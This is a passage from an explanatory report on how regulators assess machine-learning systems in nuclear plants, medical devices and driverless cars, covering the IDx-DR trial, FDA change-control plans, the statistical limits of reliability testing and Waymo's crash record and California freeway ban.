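However, the developers train and test the networks only on images of defects, so they can measure how many defects the networks miss but not how often the networks reject a sound weld. Too many false alarms would use up the specialist's time, which the system is supposed to save.

Another proposal uses a network to pick out certain items of nuclear waste, and a conventional detector then measures their gamma radiation. This resembles Sizewell B's arrangement, in which a simple device backs up a complicated one. The network currently gets about 80% right, while the existing manual process sends nothing to the wrong place. As ONR describes it, the detector checks the items the network has picked out, so it would catch one picked out by mistake but might never measure one the network had missed.

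ONR found no fundamental reason the proposals would conflict with existing rules. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because the partners discussed mock safety cases in workshops, and nobody had yet collected the training data for a third proposal, on radioactive sludge. The government also funded the project partly to speed up the use of AI. ONR says the report is not a formal regulatory position.

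Maintenance is not always a low-risk use of AI, either, because a system with no safety function can still affect one. In an example from CNSC, ONR and NRC, an AI system analyses a turbine's records and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then stops unexpectedly more often, and each stop can trigger a reactor shutdown, so the protection system has to operate more often than its designers intended.

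### Advice to operators

An AI system that advises control room staff could detect a developing fault or suggest a response. No standard specifically covers such a system. CNSC, ONR and NRC would expect the plant's operator to find the nearest standards, such as those for control rooms and safety software, identify where they do not fit, and add protection to cover the gaps.

The main difficulty is that operators may not be able to tell when the advice is wrong. They can learn the logic of a conventional protection circuit by heart and notice when it malfunctions, but they cannot do this with a large network. They may start to accept all of the network's advice because it is usually right. Adelard also warns against adding a person mainly to have someone to blame.

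In British practice, as ONR describes it, automatic systems should deal with fast faults for the first 30 minutes without human action. An adviser that is wrong in the first few minutes of an accident should therefore do limited damage, provided nobody lets its advice override the automatic systems.

### Protection

The regulators are least willing to rely on AI to shut down a reactor or cool it in an accident. The 2024 paper puts AI-based protection in its most demanding category because people may not have time to check the output. The AI has to work, or something more robust has to compensate when it fails. The three regulators expect AI to be "very challenging" to justify where a failure would have very serious consequences.

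In its summary of the 2026 research, ONR reports that nobody has yet found a suitable way to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences. But it also sees signs that the right architecture could make some systems containing AI safe enough. One such architecture uses a run-time monitor, a simple conventional component that checks the AI's output and blocks anything outside safe limits.

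Monitoring a network's output suits control better than protection. If a network adjusts the flow of coolant, a monitor can keep the flow above a safe minimum. A protection system has only two outputs, "shut down" and "carry on", and each is sometimes right. To detect that "carry on" is wrong, the monitor would have to detect the accident itself. It would then be a conventional protection system, and the plant could rely on it without the network.

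A plant could still let a network shut the reactor down early but not let it stop the conventional system from acting. If the network missed a fault, the plant would be no worse protected than before. The network would also cause unnecessary shutdowns, which lose money and put extra demands on the safety systems, so the operator would have to show that the earlier warnings justified them.

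## Medical devices: from locked algorithms to approved plans for change

The FDA treats a learned model roughly like any other medical device, requiring evidence that it works for a stated use. No American rule excludes learned models from medical devices, even when a patient's sight or life depends on the result. In 1995 the FDA approved PAPNET, which used neural networks to look for suspicious cells in cervical smears that laboratory staff had already passed as normal.

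The amount of evidence depends on the route to market. Manufacturers of the riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires them to show that the device is safe and effective. Most other devices that need a review go through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate. A novel device with moderate risks can take a third route, De Novo, and then serve as a predicate for later devices.

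### Why manufacturers locked their models

For years manufacturers froze, or "locked", their models before applying to the FDA, and the agency expected them to. No regulation required this. The practice followed from a rule for every kind of device, under which a manufacturer needs a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, whether the change is a new battery or a new set of weights. (The rule for devices with premarket approval is broader still.) A model that retrained itself every night might need 365 applications a year, so the rule in effect excluded adaptive models.

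Locking a model also makes a clinical trial easier to interpret. If the model changes during the trial, the result is an average over several versions, some of which the manufacturer will never sell.

### The IDx-DR trial

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system in any field of medicine that could make a diagnosis without a clinician also reading the images. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes but is easiest to treat early. The FDA expedited its review, according to the University of Iowa Research Park (2018). *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial that preceded the review.

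Ten ordinary doctors' offices enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. Staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. If the software rejected the pictures as too poor, they took more, eventually using drops to widen the pupils. Specialist photographers then took pictures of the same eyes with equipment that captured more than twice as much of the retina. Three expert readers at a separate centre graded those images by majority vote, without seeing the software's results.

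IDx paid for the trial, and Abràmoff was a director and shareholder of the company, so the precautions against tampering are important. An outside firm locked the software before the trial, kept the images and results away from IDx, and did all the maintenance. The cut-off at which the software reports disease was also fixed in advance, and nobody analysed the results early.

The two main measures were sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the software flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the software clears. People counted as having the disease if they had retinopathy that was more than mild, or swelling at the centre of the retina.

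| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 198 with disease | 621 without |
| Correct results | 173 | 556 |
| Estimate | 87.2% | 90.7% |
| 95% confidence interval | 81.8% to 91.2% | 88.3% to 92.7% |
| Level the trial had to rule out | 75% | 77.5% |
| Goal discussed with the FDA | 85% | 82.5% |

The specificity estimate is slightly higher than 556 out of 621 (89.5%) because the planned analysis corrected for a change in recruitment. Partway through the trial, investigators began recruiting people with poorly controlled blood sugar to find enough cases.

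Abràmoff and colleagues write that the system exceeded its goals, and its estimated performance did. The trial establishes that sensitivity is above 75%, which was the formal test of success, but not that it is above 85%, because the confidence interval starts at 81.8%. Even if the software was wrong about all 40 people whose reference images could not be graded, its sensitivity was still about 81%.

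The analysis left out another 33 people because the software could not use their photographs, and ten of them had the disease. Counting those ten as missed would lower the detection rate to 173 out of 208, or 83%. That is probably too harsh, since a clinic can refer anyone whose photographs are unusable.

An almost identical version of the system had detected 97% of cases in a laboratory test on stored images. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop to 87% partly to novice photographers and partly to a stricter reference standard, which could reveal disease that the software's own photographs did not show. Even honest developers may therefore overestimate how well their software performs if they test it only on stored images.

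IDx-DR misses about 13% of cases, so as a protective system it would not reach even SIL 1, which allows 10%. The FDA's decision was still reasonable. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should, and in earlier studies that used a similar standard, ophthalmologists who looked directly into the eye found between 33% and 73% of cases. The software also detected 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease.

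False alarms make up a larger share of referrals when fewer patients have the disease. If 100 of 1,000 patients have it, the software would refer about 87 of them, along with about 84 of the 900 who do not. Nearly half the referrals would be unnecessary, but a specialist examines everyone referred, so the harm is mostly lost time and worry. The software also checks for only this disease. In the trial, it did not flag six people with a possible sign of glaucoma, which an eye doctor might have noticed.

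### Approving changes in advance

Locking an algorithm slows improvement, because a manufacturer that collects better data may have to file a new application before it can give patients a better model. In 2019 the FDA proposed reviewing such changes in advance, and in December 2022 Congress gave it explicit authority to do so in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A manufacturer now needs no new application for a change that follows a *predetermined change control plan* the FDA authorised along with the device.

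The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which covers all three routes to market. Unlike the conditions in the statute, it is not binding. An earlier text, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), uses invented examples to explain how a plan works.

In one of the FDA's examples, software in an intensive care unit reads a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen level, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain the model to give fewer false alarms. The FDA leaves the figures blank, so suppose the original model catches 90% of unstable episodes and the plan allows a new version to do at most 2 percentage points worse.

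The plan first describes the change, which is to produce fewer false alarms from the same signals while keeping sensitivity at 88% or higher. A protocol then specifies where the new data will come from, how the manufacturer will keep the test data separate, how it will retrain the model, what the new version must achieve, and how hospitals will find out about the update. The plan ends by assessing the benefits and risks, such as the risk that an alarm that sounds less often will miss more patients.

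Passing the test can require many episodes. If the new model catches 90% of the episodes in the test set, the manufacturer needs about 865 episodes for the 95% confidence interval to stay above 88%. With 200 episodes, the lower end of the interval would be about 86%, and the manufacturer could not release the update under the plan, even though the new model might be just as good.

The FDA's example sensibly compares each new version with the original device. If each version only had to come within 2 points of the one before, sensitivity could fall from 90% to 80% over five updates that all passed.

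A plan covers only changes that the manufacturer foresaw, and only if it tests them in the way it promised.

| Change, from the FDA's examples | New application? |
|---|---|
| Retrain the alarm as planned and pass the test | No |
| Advertise that the retrained alarm can also predict instability before it starts | Yes, the plan has no test for predictions |
| Run skin-lesion software on two more phones whose cameras meet the plan's specification | No |
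| Run it on images from a heat-sensing camera | Yes, the plan does not include that camera |
| Offer it to patients instead of clinicians | Yes, the plan does not deal with the new risks |
| Retrain ventilator software as planned, but check it against a different reference standard | Yes, the manufacturer did not follow the protocol |

A device that departs from its plan will generally count as adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA can seize it or go to court. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) reads the current version as requiring a new application when a change cannot meet the plan's acceptance criteria.

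In principle, a plan can even allow an adaptive model, which updates itself. The FDA writes that it "will consider" such plans and suggests limiting how far the updates can go. Plans may also let the model develop differently at each hospital. Testing each hospital's version could then be the obstacle, because one intensive care unit might take years to record 865 unstable episodes, and by then the model would have changed again.

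The FDA saw the results for the IDx-DR model that went on sale. Under a plan for change, it sees results for only the first version, along with a procedure for producing later ones, and the manufacturer decides whether each later version has passed. The FDA therefore has to rely on the manufacturer's records and quality system, much as it would under the management-based rules that Coglianese and Lazer describe. It asks that plans cover a limited number of specific changes, which reduces the risk, but someone still has to check whether manufacturers apply their own tests honestly.

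### How good the evidence is in practice

Few devices have had a trial as careful as IDx-DR's. By September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, according to MedTech Dive. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, gives a slightly higher count and notes that most came through the 510(k) pathway and that radiology has far more of them than any other field.

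Estimates of how many AI medical devices had prospective studies, which test a device on new patients instead of stored records, vary widely. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu et al., 2021) found that 126 of 130 devices had only retrospective studies when their makers applied for authorization. *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (Chouffani El Fassi et al., 2024) classed 148 of 521 devices, or 28%, as prospectively validated, but found no published clinical validation for 226. Newer devices may have better evidence, but a gap this large probably also reflects different definitions.

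A retrospective study can be enough for the FDA when software only moves urgent X-rays to the top of a radiologist's list. The radiologist reads every X-ray anyway, so a test on stored images provides most of the evidence the FDA needs. Such a test provides much less of the evidence needed for software that works alone, or whose results depend on how well a busy nurse takes a photograph.

Similarity to an already cleared device is a weaker basis for clearance than it sounds. Muehlematter and colleagues (2023), in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices and their 510(k) predicate networks*, found that more than a third of the AI devices they traced descended directly from devices that did not use AI. A neural network can have the same purpose as an older program but fail on quite different patients. Performance can also slip a little at each step in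 a long chain of predicates, as it could over a series of updates.

Congress partly closed this gap for devices with change plans. A competitor that uses such a device as its predicate must compare its product with the version the FDA originally reviewed, unless the FDA has cleared the updated version through a later application.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., JAMA Health Forum, 2025) examined 950 devices and found 182 recalls affecting 60 of them, about 6%. Roughly 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause, and few of the recalled devices had been through a clinical trial.

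This is a reason to want more trials, but it does not show that a missing trial caused the recalls, since most devices that stayed on the market had no trial either. Recalls are also a poor measure of accuracy. Clinic staff notice a crash at once, but a program that misses 20% of tumours instead of the 10% its maker promised could go undetected for years, because they don't know which patients it missed.

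Only monitoring after sale would catch that. Malek reports in *FDA Seeks Input on Real World Performance of AI Enabled Medical Devices* that in September 2025 the FDA was still asking the public for practical ways to do it. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working well, but that this is "not always happening".

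### Generative devices

The FDA had not authorised any generative AI device by September 2026, according to MedTech Dive, but it has no rule against them. It has granted breakthrough status, which speeds up review, to a few generative tools, including two that interpret chest X-rays and draft the radiologist's report.

The FDA has also cleared chest X-ray software derived from a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) describes software that finds and locates abnormalities such as lung nodules. Its maker can compare those outputs with expert readings, much as IDx did. A drafted report is much harder to score, because two good reports can use different words and a bad one can contain errors that no checklist includes.

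In August 2026 the FDA asked for advice on this problem in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is not draft guidance and does not propose a policy. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the FDA's main concern, that the range of possible inputs and outputs "may be too large" for the usual testing to be practical.

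The paper suggests assessing generative devices somewhat as hospitals assess doctors. A manufacturer would first test the device on standard sets of cases, then confirm the results in clinical conditions. For the report-writing tool, the clinical step could mean drafting reports alongside radiologists for a few months without anyone acting on the drafts. The FDA would decide how much evidence to ask for based on how independently the device acts and how badly a wrong answer could hurt someone.

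The comparison with doctors has limits. An examiner can infer a great deal about a medical student's other abilities from a few hundred questions, because people who can diagnose a rare heart condition can nearly always read a dosage table too. Developers cannot assume this of a language model, so clinical confirmation seems the more important half of the proposal.

Many device makers would build on a foundation model that another company controls. Under the proposal, that company could voluntarily give the FDA a confidential file about the model, which device makers could cite with the company's permission. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) points out that the file would not authorise the model for any use, and that device makers would still have to prove their own products safe. The FDA would evaluate the finished product, which is the right thing to test, but the file alone would not stop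 the company from changing the model afterwards.

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards. *Regulating a Moving Target*, a regulatory consultant's analysis (Lenz, 2026), says the agency has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it. Lenz also objects that the paper never explains how a manufacturer should specify what a generative device is supposed to do, without which nobody can set a pass mark. The objection is fair, and monitoring does not answer it, because monitoring also requires a definition of failure.

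A pilot scheme called TEMPO already partly makes the trade by exempting participating companies from premarket authorisation while they collect data from real patients. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone through an AI voice agent. Many other companies are keeping to uses that do not need FDA review.

The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The FDA's position is even less settled on AI agents that plan and carry out several steps. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that some may count as medical devices, depending on what they do.

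### The European route

In the EU, private organisations called notified bodies assess most medical devices that carry more than minimal risk. As in America, a manufacturer can sometimes rely on clinical data from a similar device, but it must show that it has sufficient access to that data. This makes it harder to use a competitor's evidence than under 510(k).

The EU's AI Act adds a second set of duties. An AI-based device generally counts as high-risk if a notified body has to assess it. The maker of a high-risk device must manage risks throughout the device's life, use suitable training and test data, keep technical records and logs, make human oversight possible, and achieve appropriate levels of accuracy and robustness. These duties apply whatever the type of model, so they would cover both IDx-DR and a language model, and they do not require either to be deterministic.

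The Act does not specify what level of accuracy is appropriate. The manufacturer must state and justify the accuracy its device achieves, so much depends on the notified body and on technical standards. IDx, by contrast, agreed its goals with the FDA before the trial, which left less room for argument afterwards. To analyse risks, manufacturers can use ISO/TS 24971-2 (2026), which explains how to apply ISO 14971, the international standard on medical device risk, to machine learning. It does not set a minimum level of performance either.

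The Act treats adaptive models much as section 515C does. If a maker specifies in advance how a system may change as it learns, and the first assessment covers those changes, the changes do not require a new assessment under the Act. The maker must still follow the separate European rules on changes to medical devices.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

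## How much testing can prove

IDx needed about 800 usable results to show that its software detects more than 75% of cases. Showing that a system hardly ever fails takes far more tests, and a short calculation gives the minimum number.

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* each time it has to act, and each result is independent of the others. The system passes one test with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The testers want confidence *C* that the true failure probability is below *p*. They need a run of successes so long that a system with failure probability *p* would complete it with a probability of only 1 − *C*. Setting (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> equal to 1 − *C* and taking logarithms gives:

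*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

When *p* is small, this comes to about 3/*p* tests at 95% confidence and 4.6/*p* at 99%.

| Claim | Confidence | Testing needed without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| The gas valve's network misses at most one rupture in 500 | 95% | About 1,500 simulated ruptures |
| A protection system fails at most once in 10,000 demands | 99% | About 46,000 simulated demands |
| Flight software fails at most once in a billion hours | 95% | About 3 billion hours |
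| A driverless car kills no more people per mile than American drivers do | 95% | About 275 million miles |

Simulation makes the first two feasible. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need about 1,000 years for the third.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that their death rate was no higher than the US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Showing this with 95% confidence would take 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars went on sale.

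All these figures are minimums, because they apply only if the test produces no failures. If one person dies during the test, the required distance rises from 275 million miles to about 435 million. The formula is also valid only if the tests resemble real use, the software stays the same and the testers can recognise a failure.

### Two arguments from 1993

In 1993, when digital flight controls were still fairly new in airliners, two pairs of researchers argued that no practical amount of testing could confirm that the controls were as reliable as regulators wanted.

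Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average it would run for about 1.1 million years before failing. Even 10,000 copies running side by side would take 114 years to produce one failure, and test budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies.

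Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined two possible shortcuts. One is to extrapolate from how reliability improves as programmers remove bugs. In an earlier experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take 340,000 years.

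The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Testing cannot rule out a weaker correlation between failures. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably not produce a joint failure, yet the system would fail more than 300 times as often as designers would calculate if they assumed independence.

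Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that rarely have to act and are quick to test. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time before a failure is about 1.3 years instead of 1.1 million. This helps with shut-off valves, but not with flight controls, which process ten or more inputs a second.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by calculating the chance that a program with *t*<sub>0</sub> failure-free hours behind it will run for another *t* hours without failure. For an observer who starts with no other information, this chance is *t*<sub>0</sub>/(*t* + *t*<sub>0</sub>). After 1,000 failure-free hours, there is a 50% chance of another 1,000 but only a 0.1% chance of another million. For a 50% chance of another billion,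 the observer must first see a billion hours without failure.

Fixing bugs does not get around this, because the remaining bugs rarely appear. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a worse fault.

They were almost as doubtful about evidence from the development process. If all *n* systems produced by a method have succeeded, and nothing else is known about the method, the chance that the next one will succeed is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After 20 successes, the next system still has about a 5% chance of falling short.

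### The case for excluding what can only be tested

These results are probably the best argument for exclusion. Tests can support a claim of about one failure in 10,000 demands, or somewhat better, but a flight control system needs to be thousands of times more reliable. Engineers try to fill the gap with simple design, code review and proofs, but these give little assurance about a large neural network.

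*Design for Validation* argues that engineers should build only systems they can rigorously validate, and treats the software-dependent Airbus A320 as premature. Kästner (2015), in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, argues similarly that if engineers cannot guarantee how long a program will take on one type of computer, they should choose a more predictable type instead of collecting statistics on the unpredictable one. Kästner's company sells tools for analysing timing, but the advice is sound where a predictable alternative can do the job.

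As in aviation and nuclear power, nobody knows how much reliability this other evidence adds. Littlewood and Strigini's criticism also covers DO-178. They quote an admission in one edition of that guidance that no available method could estimate the probability of software errors with enough confidence. Regulators had to approve airliners before the aircraft had built up their excellent record.

The argument also applies only to very demanding targets. It is a good reason to keep a large network out of an airliner's flight controls. For a small network controlling the gas valve, 1,500 good simulations would be enough, so the argument gives no reason to exclude it. A rule that excludes machine learning at every integrity level therefore needs another justification.

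### Counting what engineers already know

Developers know something about a car before they put it on the road. Bayesian statistics lets an assessor count this earlier evidence by starting with a *prior* (a set of probabilities for how reliable the system might be) and updating it with test results. But a complete prior includes many details that nobody can justify, and if the tests produce few or no failures, those details can determine the resulting reliability estimate.

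In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) use conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports and then, of the priors that fit those beliefs, uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

Suppose an assessor has confidence θ that a car's death rate per mile is no higher than a very low target ε, and wants to show that it is below *p*, the human rate. After *n* miles without a death, the assessor can claim at least this much confidence:

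θ(1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup> / [θ(1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup> + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>]

In one of their examples, the assessor is 90% confident before any road tests that the car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. In the worst case, the remaining 10% is the probability that the car is slightly more dangerous than a human driver, because a much more dangerous car would probably cause a death early in testing. A car 100 times safer than human drivers has a 99% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, and the slightly more dangerous car has a 47% chance. Multiplying these chances by the initial probabilities gives 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.89 for the safe car and 0.1 × 0.47 = 0.047 for the dangerous one. Dividing 0.89 by the sum of the two gives 95%, which is the assessor's confidence that the car is safe after 69 million miles without a death.

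An assessor who already has good reason to be 90% confident needs 69 million miles, rather than Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. One who starts out only 10% confident needs 476 million. Zhao and colleagues suggest that high initial confidence could come from backing up the learned software with simple safety systems that engineers can verify in the conventional way.

This method is better than assuming no prior knowledge, and it makes the assessor state the assumption that matters most. The 1993 results still hold. Starting from the same 90% confidence, an assessor would still need about 750 million hours of testing to show that flight software fails less than once in a billion hours. An assessor who started at 95% would need no tests, but the claim would rest entirely on the earlier evidence.

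Records of past driving also have to be detailed enough to show what kind of errors occurred. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides when a car should brake. If a log lists four errors in 50,000 decisions, it matters a great deal whether the car braked needlessly or failed to brake. Salako and Muhammad find that assessors who use logs without this detail can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to be cautious.

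### Redundancy and easier targets

Designers can also avoid needing such a reliable program by dividing the job between two protection systems, each with a modest reliability target, as Sizewell B's designers did. This works only if the two systems do not fail together, which is hard to establish when both are complicated programs, as the 27 versions showed.

The reliability of two systems together is easier to establish if the second is simple enough that engineers can argue it has no faults. Suppose tests show that a network misses at most one emergency in 1,000, and engineers are 99% sure that its backup has no design faults. Even if a faulty backup failed every time the network did, both would miss only about one emergency in 100,000. Engineers also need evidence for the 99%. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an engineer relying only on the track record of the method used to build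 the backup would need 98 fault-free backups in a row to justify that confidence.

Sometimes a lower target is good enough. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where human surgeons make enough mistakes that a moderately reliable robot could reduce the risk. Driving is similar. Assuming an average speed of 30 miles per hour, American drivers kill someone about once in 3 million hours, so a self-driving car could match them while being about 300 times less reliable than the flight software.

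Injuries are even more common, so testers can measure them much sooner. Human drivers are involved in 3.77 injury crashes per million miles in the cities served by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. A company could show that its cars do better by driving about 800,000 miles without an injury crash.

### Waymo's record

Waymo's cars have driven much further than that, and they are the fullest trial so far of judging a learned system by its results. Waymo's published analysis covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026. The table compares the cars' crashes with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance. Some of the counts are calculated from percentages in the analysis.

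| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | About 183 | About 1,024 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Injury, two vehicles at an intersection | 15 | 404 | 96% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 88 | 169 | 48% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |

Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. It takes data on its own crashes from reports that federal rules require, and data on human drivers' crashes from police records for the same counties. It then adjusts the human crash rate to give more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, since some streets are more dangerous than others.

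The biggest correction is for crashes that nobody reports to the police. Waymo raises the human crash rate to account for these, using a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. This national estimate may be wrong for these cities, but the reduction would still be about 74% without any correction.

An independent study also favours Waymo, though by a smaller margin. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) reports an exception in Austin. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, is more sceptical of the study and points out that data on driverless cars are much harder to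 sort through than data on human drivers.

Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) also note that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Its figures cannot be used to predict how the cars would do in snow, because none of the five areas gets much. The comparison with human drivers is not adjusted for the time of day, and those drivers include people who were drunk or looking at their phones.

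Even so, Waymo's cars are unlikely to be more dangerous than the average driver on these streets, because the reduction is too large and researchers can download the data and check it. But the analysis supports a claim only about particular cities, and "safer than average" is a fairly low standard for software, since the average includes drunk drivers.

### What the miles cannot show about deaths

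Waymo's main comparison puts deaths and serious injuries in one category, so it does not measure deaths separately. The 95% reduction in that category rests on only three crashes. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, which is still excellent.

At the national rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would kill about three people in 271.3 million miles. Even if Waymo's cars had not been involved in any deaths, the record would fall just short of showing, with 95% confidence, that they match that rate. The national rate is also an imperfect comparison because it includes motorways and country roads.

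Showing an improvement over human drivers is much harder. Zhao and colleagues report that Kalra and Paddock's method requires about 5 billion miles to show a death rate 20% below theirs. Waymo added roughly 50 million miles between March and June 2026, and at that pace it would take more than 20 years to drive 5 billion.

A car that causes so few serious injuries will probably also cause fewer deaths, since the same crashes often cause both. But a rare software fault could make a car do something catastrophic without first causing a series of minor crashes.

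### The freeway ban

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Six days earlier, three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic.

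Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the DMV imposed the ban because Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective action. Waymo replied that the incidents at the closure had involved no collisions or injuries. It also stopped freeway rides in its other markets. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, counts the California pause as the state's second that year.

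Waymo's safety figures could not have settled the matter. They use human crash rates that exclude freeways, and they count only crashes in which something touches a Waymo car, so a car that drives past a row of cones at speed without hitting a worker does not change them.

The DMV was right not to wait for a crash. A repeated mistake near people working on a freeway is good evidence of danger, even if nobody can calculate a rate from it. Three cars making the mistake at the same closure also suggests a fault in their shared software. But a few incidents don't show how safe the cars are on average. If Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on freeways too, the ban may lead to slightly more injuries overall.

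California restricted where one company's cars may drive because of what they had done there, but it did not exclude a type of model, and the cars continued to carry passengers on city streets. By the end of November, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

### What an update does to old miles

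Each fix changes the software, so the existing record comes from earlier versions. Waymo judges every software release separately before putting it on the road, and its 271.3 million miles were driven by a series of these releases. The miles are good evidence that Waymo's way of developing and releasing software has worked so far, but weaker evidence that the current version is safe.

Zhao and colleagues calculate how much weaker a driving record becomes as evidence of safety when the software is updated. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, which in their earlier example is enough to show with 95% confidence that it is as safe as a human driver. The new version may need more miles to support the same claim, depending on how sure the assessor is that it is no worse than the old one.

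| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

Even a 1% doubt about whether an update has broken something takes many miles to reduce, because only miles driven by the new version count, however well the old one drove. At Waymo's recent pace, the whole fleet would take about five weeks to drive 19 million miles. A tenth of the fleet would take nearly a year, and by then there would probably be another version.

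The new version in the last row needs more than the 69 million miles the old version needed in total, because the assessor starts with a weaker belief about it. The assessor began with 90% confidence that the old version was 100 times safer than people, but believes only that the new one is probably no worse.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, criticise the usual practice of keeping either all the old evidence or none of it. In their example, the software stays the same but the season changes from winter to summer, and the assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous. In that case, 1,000 trouble-free driving scenarios from winter can replace about 120 from summer. Their method does not yet cover software updates.

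Companies can limit the danger by giving a new version to a few cars first and adding more as evidence of its safety accumulates. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) describes a proposal by Bishop and colleagues, who call this "confidence bootstrapping" and think it inevitable because any claim of safety before deployment has a real chance of being wrong. Companies can also track injuries instead of deaths. If an update doubled Waymo's rate of injury crashes across the whole fleet, the company would probably notice within about a month, but it would take far longer to notice a doubling of deaths.

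### UL 4600 and the "careful and competent" driver

Mileage cannot settle whether a new version is safe, so regulators need another way to decide. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, in which the developer chooses claims, such as "the car stays out of closed lanes", and supports them with evidence that an assessor can challenge. The standard does not prescribe a technology or set a maximum crash rate.

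A safety case also has to remain valid when the software is updated. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) describes recent thinking in which the argument covers future releases as well as the current one. Developers can attach measurements, called safety performance indicators, to each claim to check whether it still holds. If the claim is that cars stay out of closed lanes, three cars entering one would be immediate evidence against it, even if none crashed.

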